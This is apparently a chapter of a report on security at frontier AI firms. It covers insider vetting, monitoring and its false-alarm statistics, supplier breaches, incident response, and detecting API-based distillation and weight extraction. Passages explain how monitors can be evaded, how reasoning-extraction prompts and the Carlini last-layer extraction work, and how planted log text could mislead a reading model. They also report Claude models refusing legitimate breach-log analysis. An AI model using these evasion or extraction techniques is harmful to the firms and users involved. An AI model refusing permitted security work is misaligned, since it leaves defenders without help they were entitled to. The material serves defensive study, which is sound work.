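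Monitoring software can learn each person's normal behaviour and flag changes, such as an engineer suddenly opening hundreds of another team's documents. Most of these changes will have an innocent explanation, so an investigator has to look at several signs together. In Ding's case, the signs included large uploads, a long stay abroad and an undeclared company. For firms that face state attackers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest compulsory holidays and job rotation, because some schemes come to light only when another person takes over the work. They also suggest planting misinformation, with a slightly different false detail for each group, so that the firm can tell which group a leak came from.

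Staff under foreign pressure need help as well as scrutiny. An employee whose family has been threatened will probably keep quiet if they expect to lose their job for reporting it. A firm can instead promise to move them to less sensitive work on full pay while it contacts the authorities. Limiting each employee's access also protects them, since someone who cannot copy the model's weights without help is less useful to threaten.

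When someone leaves, the firm has to close their accounts, cancel their access keys, recover their devices and check what they copied in their last months, including before they resigned, because people often prepare to leave well before they announce it. The Department of Justice prosecuted Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car programme for Uber, after he downloaded thousands of files from an internal server. Prosecutors said he took a trade secret as he was leaving.

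Firms cannot erase what departing employees remember. A contract can forbid them to reveal secrets, but California, where several frontier firms are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateur attackers could exploit former employees.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examines how to protect algorithmic insights. It draws on a May 2025 workshop with 20 specialists, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time. The specialists' top concern was consistently human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people by bribery, pressure or conversation.

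The same insight may be in code, documents and people's memories, so a thief needs to reach only one of these. Some leaks involve no hacking. Someone can read a researcher's screen on a train or photograph a whiteboard through a window, and an employee may reveal too much in a conference talk. Outsiders can also work out some techniques from how a finished model behaves.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a firm cannot focus on protecting a few large files, as it can with weights.

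The paper mainly recommends compartmentalisation, or dividing research into separate areas and letting people see only the areas they need. It sets out five levels of protection for research insights, each adding to the ones below it. They correspond to the same attacker classes as RAND's levels for model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
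| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; security training; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people; screening of new staff; behaviour monitoring; limits on copying text and capturing screens; no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | Two people present for access to the most sensitive insights; soundproof rooms; strict travel rules; reporting of personal relationships; review of publications and social media |
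| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Isolated buildings; government-style clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; nobody in more than one top-secret compartment; living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers may already have the measures at levels 1 and 2. Level 3 resembles what security-conscious defence contractors do, and levels 4 and 5 might need government help. But the Ding case shows why a list of controls is a poor guide to how well they work. Google already monitored data transfers and analysed staff behaviour, which the study places at level 3, and it still missed Ding's theft for more than a year and a half.

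The specialists disagreed about the higher security levels. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary computer security doubted that they were worth the money. Both groups agreed that the strictest measures would disrupt research. At level 5, for example, nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments, which would make it harder for AI researchers to combine ideas from different areas, as they often need to do.

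How much a firm does to protect an insight should depend on how soon competitors would discover it themselves. If they are likely to do so within a few months, restricting an entire research team could harm the firm more than a leak would. A method that would give a rival several years' advantage justifies much more disruption. A firm can also set different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for most insights.

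### Restricting staff by nationality

Some US politicians want to know whether firms keep Chinese nationals out of their most sensitive jobs. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) contains a letter to nine companies about this espionage. The letter cites a report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that people with family or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable to pressure.

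This concern is reasonable because vetting cannot predict a threat that arrives years after someone joins, and a firm may never find out that an employee is under pressure. Excluding people from a role takes effect before any theft of weights, which is valuable because nobody can undo one.

But US law limits what firms can do. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from treating workers worse because of their national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act restricts hiring and firing based on citizenship status. There are exceptions, such as for jobs that require a government security clearance, but a firm acting on its own initiative may not qualify. Export rules treat showing some controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, but they exempt permanent residents. Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021, as Mint's *500 secret AI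 files and a China startup* reports, so a policy copied from those rules would not have covered him.

A ban could also drive away some of a firm's best researchers. Many leading AI scientists in the United States come from China, and they have less reason to stay at a firm that closes its most important work to them. Some would take the insights they carry in their heads to a competitor, possibly in China, so a ban could cause the kind of leak it was supposed to prevent.

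Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Levandowski took Google's files before joining an American company. The senators' April 2026 letter cited Ding's conviction as evidence of Chinese espionage, but the judge threw out the espionage counts four months later. The judge had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). A foreign intelligence service that knew of a ban could bribe someone of another nationality, or threaten a US citizen with relatives abroad.

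The US government's experience shows the danger of basing suspicion on origin. According to The Wire China, most prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin under the Justice Department's "China Initiative" failed, and rights groups criticised them before the Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. The cases show how much harm an investigation can do to people whom the government cannot prove guilty. A failed prosecution does not necessarily mean there was no risk, since criminal courts demand strong evidence.

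The alternative is to base restrictions on a person's role and behaviour. Everyone who can reach the weights would answer the same questions about foreign income, outside work and possible pressure on relatives, and nobody could copy the weights on their own. Firms would also review everyone's bulk downloads and uploads. These reviews could have exposed both Levandowski, who downloaded thousands of files from a server, and Ding, who uploaded files to a personal account.

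This approach is weakest against a planted employee who works normally and memorises what they learn, because there may be no unusual behaviour to detect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that such people are hard to find, and rely on compartments to confine each one to a single area of research. They regard government-style clearance as a more direct but still imperfect defence. Clearance can take foreign ties into account while assessing each person individually, and seems justified for the few roles with the widest access. A general ban by nationality would add little protection for weights that nobody can copy alone, and would cause serious legal problems and human hardship.

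### What monitoring costs

Insider controls can damage the working culture that makes a research firm productive. Researchers often solve problems by talking to people on other teams, and limiting what each team is allowed to know prevents some of those conversations. Staff who know that the firm records their activity may also stop putting doubts in writing, including doubts about whether a model is safe.

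Someone preparing to report a safety problem can look much like a thief to monitoring software, because both may open documents outside their usual work, save copies and contact people outside the firm. Reviewing publications and planting false details can identify a journalist's source as easily as they can identify a spy. It is hard to measure how many people these practices deter from reporting problems, because those who stay silent leave no record.

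Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at level 2 and behaviour monitoring at level 3. A firm that followed this order would give staff a safe way to raise concerns before it started watching them closely.

The law offers whistleblowers some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a US official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. That may not help a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but has no reason to think the firm has broken the law. California's law on frontier AI goes further by protecting certain safety staff who report a serious danger to public safety and requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

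An internal reporting channel is not anonymous if the security team can see who opened its page. A firm can run the channel outside its own network, require two people to approve any search of an individual's activity, and keep a record of those searches for someone outside the security team to review. It can also focus most of its monitoring on bulk transfers of sensitive files and not monitor private conversations. This monitoring would still have caught Ding's uploads, and someone reporting a safety concern rarely needs to take large numbers of design documents.

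## Detecting and responding to an intrusion

Access controls and staff vetting make theft harder, but a firm has to assume that someone will eventually get in. An outsider with a stolen login looks much like the employee who owns it, so the security team has to recognise the intruder by what they do and stop them before they finish copying the model's weights.

### Logs, alerts and decoys

To detect an intrusion, a firm first needs logs, which are automatic records of who signed in and from where, who opened or copied sensitive files, what ran on the servers that hold weights, how much data each machine sent out, and who changed permissions or code. Skilled intruders often delete their traces, so the firm should send the logs immediately to a separate system that ordinary administrators cannot edit. It also has to keep them for years. Google could trace Linwei Ding's first uploads only because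 it still had records from 19 months earlier.

A gap in the logs is hard to notice because it produces no alerts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors used Anthropic's models on platforms for grading answers. For eleven months, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Anthropic concluded that it probably had more gaps of this kind than it had thought.

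Anthropic has since widened its monitoring and now reviews records of most internal use of its AI agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar points out that one incident involving Anthropic's models had gone undetected for about three months.

Monitoring software turns logs into alerts in two main ways. Fixed rules flag actions that are nearly always suspicious, such as a laptop connecting directly to a server that holds weights. Other software, like the behaviour monitoring that firms use against insiders, spends several weeks learning what is normal for each person and machine, then flags departures from it. A new employee has no history, so the software compares them with colleagues in the same role. This method can miss an intruder who was already active during the learning period, or a thief who takes slightly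 more each week until large downloads seem normal.

The team then ranks the alerts by how unusual the activity is and how much damage it could do. For example, an unexplained attempt to read the model's weights needs an immediate response, while an odd login to the marketing department's calendar can wait until morning.

Decoys produce some of the most reliable alerts. A decoy is a file or credential that no employee has a reason to use, such as a folder named after an invented model or an access key that opens nothing. Anyone who uses one is probably an intruder, or at least someone looking where they shouldn't. Decoys work well against malicious software that collects every credential it can find, because the attacker cannot easily tell which ones are real. They are much less useful against an insider who knows which files to take.

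### The problem of false alarms

Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If 1,000 people have access to sensitive systems and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them each day, it produces 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one of those people is a thief who steals on a single day, at most one alarm that year is real, and an analyst who has dismissed thousands of false alarms could easily dismiss that one too.

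Making the monitor ten times more accurate would still leave 365 false alarms. Combining signals works better. The table assumes that each signal flags 1% of innocent people a day and has an 80% chance of flagging the thief, and that the signals are independent. The firm investigates only if every signal flags the same person on the same day.

| Signals required | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the thief | Chance that a given alarm is real |
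|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3,650 | 80% | About 1 in 4,600 |
| Two | 36.5 | 64% | About 1 in 58 |
| Three | 0.4 | 51% | 58% |

Requiring multiple signals before raising an alarm reduces false alarms much more than real ones, because two independent signals that are each wrong 1% of the time would both be wrong only once in 10,000 times. However, a firm that required three signals would miss about half of thieves who were active for only one day. If a thief were active on ten days and each day gave the firm an independent chance to detect them, the firm would catch them at least once about 99.9% of the time.

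A firm can catch some of the missed cases by combining the signals into a score instead of requiring all of them to fire. Each signal in this example is 80 times as likely to flag the thief as an innocent person, so it multiplies the odds of theft by 80. A weaker signal might only double them. Analysts start with the highest scores, and a thief who avoids one signal can still score highly because of the others.

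These calculations are wrong if the signals are not independent. Someone who moves to a new project will open unfamiliar files, download more data and perhaps work late, all for the same innocent reason. If the second signal also flagged 30% of the people whom the first had wrongly flagged, two signals would leave 1,095 false alarms a year, not 36.5. The firm therefore needs signals that come from different activities, such as building entry records and network traffic. Even then, a thief can fake one of them, as Ding did by having a colleague scan his badge.

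### Using AI to sort alerts

An analyst who spends half an hour on each of the 3,650 false alarms would need about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year. A large firm may run dozens of such monitors. Meserole told Congress that AI agents can search large volumes of security records for suspicious patterns, pick out the most serious threats and write new detection rules.

AI models can do much of the reading when a company reviews conversations for misuse. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written in the 133 million unlogged exchanges for harmful biological content. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety tests, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. To estimate how many harmful transcripts the model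 missed in a review like this, people also need to read a sample of those it did not flag.

AI models sometimes refuse to do security work. When Hugging Face investigated its July 2026 break-in, the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model, which reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events. A frontier firm can give its own security team a model with fewer restrictions, but it should arrange this before an emergency. It also has to stop intruders from planting text in the logs that misleads the model reading them.

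### Testing the defences

A firm that receives no alerts may have no intruders, or it may have monitors that don't work. Tests help it find out which.

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a particular system within an agreed time and report the flaws they find. A red team usually has a broader goal, such as copying a dummy file from the server that holds the weights, and most of the firm's defenders don't know about the exercise. The firm can then measure how long the defenders took to notice the attack and lock the red team out.

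Firms seldom publish the results of these tests. In December 2026, however, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's third level, which should stop criminal groups and insiders.

Outside researchers provide more detailed evidence. The Hacker News (2026) describes how three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to combine a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a weakness in OpenAI's login system. They took over several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository in under 72 hours. They proved their access by proposing a harmless code change, then stopped and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem about 14 hours later.

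Three researchers working for three days had resources much closer to those of RAND's OC2 attackers, who are individual professionals, than to those of a criminal group. The incident supports raising the ratings for weaker attackers now that they can use AI, although the researchers stole no weights and may never have been close to any.

OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The payment covered only the weakness on OpenAI's side. CyberMaterial reports that the company offers up to $100,000 for critical findings. It also describes another researcher who obtained an access token that ChatGPT used to identify itself to Microsoft's cloud service. An attacker with the token might have been able to reach some of the cloud systems behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and fixed it quickly.

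Bug bounties attract people with unusual skills whom the firm might never have hired, and the firm pays them only for results. But bounties mostly cover systems that the public can reach. They also work best with researchers who prefer to report flaws legally, because a criminal or a foreign government may pay more than the firm for a serious flaw.

AI systems can also search a firm's private code continuously. Anthropic's 18,000 fixed security issues are the largest published result from a frontier firm's own systems, though the count is a poor measure of how serious they were. Smaller companies also find the method useful. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, said in Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that his company uses frontier models to partly replace expensive security consultants. Another founder said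 that many of the flaws such tools find are in older systems, so the number may fall once firms have fixed those systems. It may not fall much at firms that write new code very quickly.

### Three breaches through suppliers

The best-documented recent breaches of frontier firms began with software or companies that the firms relied on.

The first began at Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for developers. Hackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a deceptive text message and exported a file of customer data. Mixpanel noticed on 8 November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025); OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives 9 November. Mixpanel handed OpenAI a copy of the file on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. On 19 December it clarified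 that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

The file contained names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no passwords, API keys or conversations. It gave no direct access to a model, but an attacker could use it to write convincing emails to developers. More than two weeks passed before OpenAI could identify whom to warn. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing the security of its other suppliers.

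The unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos involved two separate suppliers:

- In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool for connecting software to AI services. The code collected credentials from companies that installed it.
- By 2 April, Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had confirmed that the attack had affected it. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reports that another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.
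- By 4 April, Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) warned that the data might include details of how leading firms train their models.
- On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it planned to offer only to a limited group of companies. The online group that used a contractor's access and leaked Mercor data got in the same day.
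- On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the access public. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

Anthropic's August risk report probably describes the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks and included Mythos for about two of them. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, cut off the access within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw that day. It found that nobody had taken model weights, seen customer data or entered its core networks.

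Anthropic responded quickly, but its monitoring had apparently missed weeks of unauthorised use. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), security chief David Lindner thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had legitimate access. He also argued that if a random online group could get in, China must have done so already. But the group had a member with a contractor's access, so its success does not show that China got in, though a capable intelligence service might well find such a person.

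TeamPCP attacked again on 11 May 2026, this time through TanStack, a collection of open-source tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the wider campaign compromised more than 170 software packages that day. The malicious code infected two OpenAI employees' computers and stole credentials from code repositories that those employees could open. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, reports that the company found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, its production systems or its intellectual property.

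OpenAI was already introducing a defence that would have prevented the infection. After an earlier attack through another open-source package, it had begun setting employees' computers to reject packages until a minimum time after publication, which gives other people time to spot malicious ones. The two infected computers had not yet received the new settings.

The French firm Mistral lost more in the same campaign. Attackers got in through a developer's infected device and took about five gigabytes of internal code, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). They offered nearly 450 repositories for sale and said they would delete the data if Mistral paid $25,000. Mistral said the stolen code was not from its core repositories and that the attackers had not reached its research environments. In September, someone offered Mistral code for sale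 again. Amir noted in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026) that this code looked much like the material from May. When stolen code resurfaces months later, the firm has to work out whether it has suffered a second breach.

Intruders can also stay hidden for much longer than a few days. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Russian state hackers had entered its corporate email system the previous November by guessing the password of an old test account. They read messages belonging to senior executives and security staff for more than a month before Microsoft noticed. Some messages contained credentials, which the hackers later used to try to get further into the company.

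### What to do after finding an intruder

A firm should first contain the intrusion by cutting the attacker off from its systems. OpenAI isolated the infected computers and the affected accounts, ended login sessions and temporarily restricted the release of new code. If the attacker might have reached the model's weights, the firm should start by blocking outgoing traffic from the servers that store them, even if this interrupts service for customers.

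Fast containment helps much less if detection is slow. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could copy 54 gigabytes in 90 minutes, which is less than 3% of a two-terabyte model. If nobody noticed for two weeks, the thief could copy the whole model six times.

Once the firm has removed the intruder's access, it has to replace any credentials the intruder could have seen, not only those they are known to have used. If it replaces them sooner, the intruder may steal the new ones too. Replacing credentials can be disruptive. The repositories attackers reached at OpenAI held signing certificates, which computers use to check that an app really comes from OpenAI. A thief could have used them to make a fake app look genuine. Cancelling the Mac certificate immediately might have stopped genuine apps from working, so OpenAI gave users until 12 June to update. Meanwhile, it blocked Apple's approval of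 any new software signed with the old certificate.

Investigators also need to preserve evidence before anyone wipes or repairs the affected machines. They copy the disks and, if possible, the contents of memory. Shutting a machine down stops the attacker but erases its memory, which may be the best record of what they did, so disconnecting it from the network is often better. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm for this work, which also gives customers some reassurance that the company did not investigate alone.

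A frontier firm most needs to know whether the intruder reached the weights. Investigators check which accounts could read them, whether any did so unexpectedly, which machines received decryption keys and how much data left the network. Finding no evidence of theft is reassuring only if the logs would have recorded a theft. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 10% chance that someone took the weights, then find no sign of it in the logs. Their estimate should fall to about 1% if the logs would reveal 90% of thefts, but only to about 8% if the logs would reveal 20%.

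The firm then has to notify the people whom the breach could harm, including customers, suppliers and other companies whose credentials the attacker took. The law may also require a report to the authorities. Waiting for a complete investigation leaves those people exposed, but an early notice may be wrong. OpenAI's first description of the affected Mixpanel users, for example, was wrong. A firm can publish what it knows and correct it later. Contacting others can also help an investigation. OpenAI discovered that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

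Repair means fixing the flaw, rebuilding the affected machines from clean copies and looking for the same weakness elsewhere. It has to cover suppliers too. The AI infrastructure company Fireworks discovered a breach on 6 October 2026 and suffered another later that month, when criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted its research machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second group of intruders reached Fireworks' development machines the next day and took internal data, including datasets.

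A firm can respond faster if it has rehearsed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends written plans, tested procedures for alerting senior staff, and existing relationships with outside lawyers and forensic experts. The plan should also name who can shut down a customer-facing service or a training run outside working hours, since a delay could do more harm than the interruption.

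### Warning other firms

Attackers reuse their methods, so a firm that discovers an attack can help others stop the next one. The Frontier Model Forum's six members signed their voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning.
- Threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including who the attackers are, how they get in and technical signs of their presence.
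- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive through it only for safety and security. For example, a firm could fix a flaw that a competitor reported or add an attacker's known addresses to its monitors, but it could not use the information to design a better product. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has good reason to keep the details private, so outsiders cannot tell how many attacks the exchange has prevented.

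Antitrust law limits these exchanges because the members are competitors. Describing a flaw might reveal what a model can do or when the firm plans to release it, and an agreement to refuse the same customers could look like collusion. The Forum has set up legal and technical procedures to deal with this risk. Export controls can also restrict sharing technical details with foreign companies or staff. Meserole wants the government to give clearer guidance on antitrust law and export controls, and to clarify when it might have to publish information that firms give it voluntarily. The Forum warns that firms will share less if sharing can trigger a formal duty to report an incident.

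The agreement also leaves out many of the companies involved in the recent breaches, including Mistral, Mercor and Mixpanel, which are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies first, which could help Mistral but would not cover suppliers like Mercor and Mixpanel. Firms can use contracts to require prompt notice of any breach from suppliers, or share information with them through the broader security groups that other industries already use.

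In an open letter in August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations called for tested response plans and more sharing of threat information. The letter, described in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, also proposed measuring progress by how quickly organisations contain attacks. Anthropic said it contained the contractors' access to Mythos in 90 minutes. After their own breaches that spring, OpenAI wrote only that it had worked "quickly", and Mercor that it had "moved promptly".

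## Detecting attempts to copy a model through its public interface

Customers can copy part of a model through its public interface by distillation, which imitates the model's abilities, or by parameter extraction, which calculates some of its weights from its answers. Researchers have extracted a small part of the weights of a few commercial models, and frontier firms accuse competitors of distilling their models on an enormous scale.

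### Calculating weights from answers

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract precise weights from commercial language models. They targeted the last layer, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next:

scores = W × s

Here s is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and W is a table of weights with one row for each token. The length of s, called the model's width, is usually a few thousand, whereas GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

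The model calculates all 100,000 scores from a few thousand numbers, so the scores can't vary freely. If someone collects the lists of scores for many random prompts, eventually every new list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists collected before that happens is the width. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048, and their estimate was off by one. The same lists also reveal W, except for an unknown scrambling that more prompts can't remove.

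Commercial services did not return full lists of scores. But OpenAI's gave customers the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and let them use a feature called logit bias to raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the full lists by combining the two.

With OpenAI's approval, researchers extracted the whole last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they measured only the width, for under $200, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) developed a very similar method at the same time, described in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096.

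The last layer alone is far too little to run a model. In the largest open model that Carlini and colleagues tested, LLaMA 65B, it holds about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. The width is more useful to a competitor because it gives a rough idea of the model's total size. Older methods could copy whole networks almost exactly, but only small, simple ones.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, which made the attack harder or more expensive. A provider can block the attack by removing logit bias, but developers then lose a way to control the model's wording. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that some services had removed the feature and others had kept it. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that restricting access to the scores could also hurt the public, because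 the scores act as a fingerprint that customers could use to check whether a provider had quietly altered or replaced a model.

### Copying abilities

Distillation needs only the teacher model's text output. The distiller writes prompts that cover a skill, collects the teacher's answers, discards the poor ones, and trains a "student" model on the rest. In the original academic version, the student learned to match the full set of probabilities the teacher assigned to possible outputs. Public interfaces don't provide those, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Distillers can also ask the teacher to grade the student's work or write practice tasks for it.

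The most useful text for copying a model is often its reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. A model trained on these steps can learn how to solve a problem as well as what the answer is. Firms often hide or summarise the reasoning, so people trying to copy a model try to make it write the reasoning out. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's abilities in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

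Lambert notes that distillation, or training a student model on a strong model's answers, has sometimes made the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

### The campaigns of 2026

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company said three Chinese firms had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a June letter to US senators in which Anthropic accused a fourth firm, Alibaba.

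| Firm accused | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Not given separately |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | "Hundreds" |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Not given separately |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents' reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Almost 25,000 |

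On these figures, a limit on each account would miss most of the copying. The February total averages about 670 exchanges per account. Alibaba's alleged campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, and averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Across all accounts, that came to about 640,000 a day. If use was even, Anthropic would have had to cap every customer at 13 exchanges a day to halve the campaign's volume, and the operators could have made up the loss by doubling the number of accounts.

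But averages can hide heavy users. If Moonshot used fewer than 1,000 accounts, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and a limit would have worked better there.

OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February. It said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees finding ways around its access restrictions, including through intermediaries that hid where requests came from, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning to longer processes that also generated new training data, cleaned it and refined the student model's preferences.

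Google found no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracked in 2025, but it did find private companies and researchers around the world trying to copy Gemini. A firm that watched only for Chinese competitors would therefore miss some of these attempts.

### Finding accounts that work together

To catch a campaign spread over thousands of accounts, the firm has to identify which accounts belong together. It compares payment cards, network addresses, sign-up dates and hours of activity, and treats accounts that share several of these as one group. It can then limit the group's total traffic. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at coordinated times, apparently to spread the load.

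The content of the prompts is another clue. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. One such request is harmless, but if hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one narrow skill, someone is probably collecting training data.

Repetition alone would be a poor test for copying, because many honest businesses send almost the same prompt thousands of times a day. An app that summarises contracts, for instance, may add identical instructions to every document. But such a business usually has no reason to spread its requests over hundreds of accounts made to look unrelated.

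Firms also use classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort traffic into categories. Anthropic has built several to detect distillation, including some that recognise attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. According to Help Net Security, US agencies recommend looking for accounts that are constantly active and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use. Honest customers can also show these patterns, for example by leaving an AI agent running overnight.

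A firm that detects a campaign early can watch it develop. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Resellers called transfer stations make copying attempts harder to detect. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the grey market that supplies it there. Most of this trade does not depend on distillation, since the buyers include students, professors and programmers, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated requests.

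Some transfer stations also sell records of their customers' conversations to model makers. The distiller then never contacts the American firm, and the prompts look genuine because real people wrote them for their own purposes. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that this trade makes distillation hard to stop entirely. The firm can shut down the reseller's accounts if it finds them, but it can't recover conversations the reseller has already sold.

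### What the defences cost honest customers

Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive to open. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the three routes fraudsters exploited most. But Uren reports that resellers use forged documents and foreign phone numbers to try to get past these checks, and recruit people in low-income countries to complete them in person. Stricter checks are probably better at stopping amateurs from copying a model than at stopping companies with large budgets. They also require honest students and small companies to hand over personal documents and wait for approval.

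Hiding a model's reasoning deprives distillers of some of the best training material. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning to users. The change makes it harder for customers to see where an answer went wrong, and it removes material that researchers had been using in their own work. Distillers can partly get around the restriction by asking the model to explain its answer. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

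The firm can also make its answers less useful for training a copy. US agencies suggest varying the style of answers, reducing the depth of reasoning, or sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. Google already uses real-time defences that can make a student model perform worse. Distillers who know about the change will open another account, so keeping it secret may lead them to waste months training on poor data.

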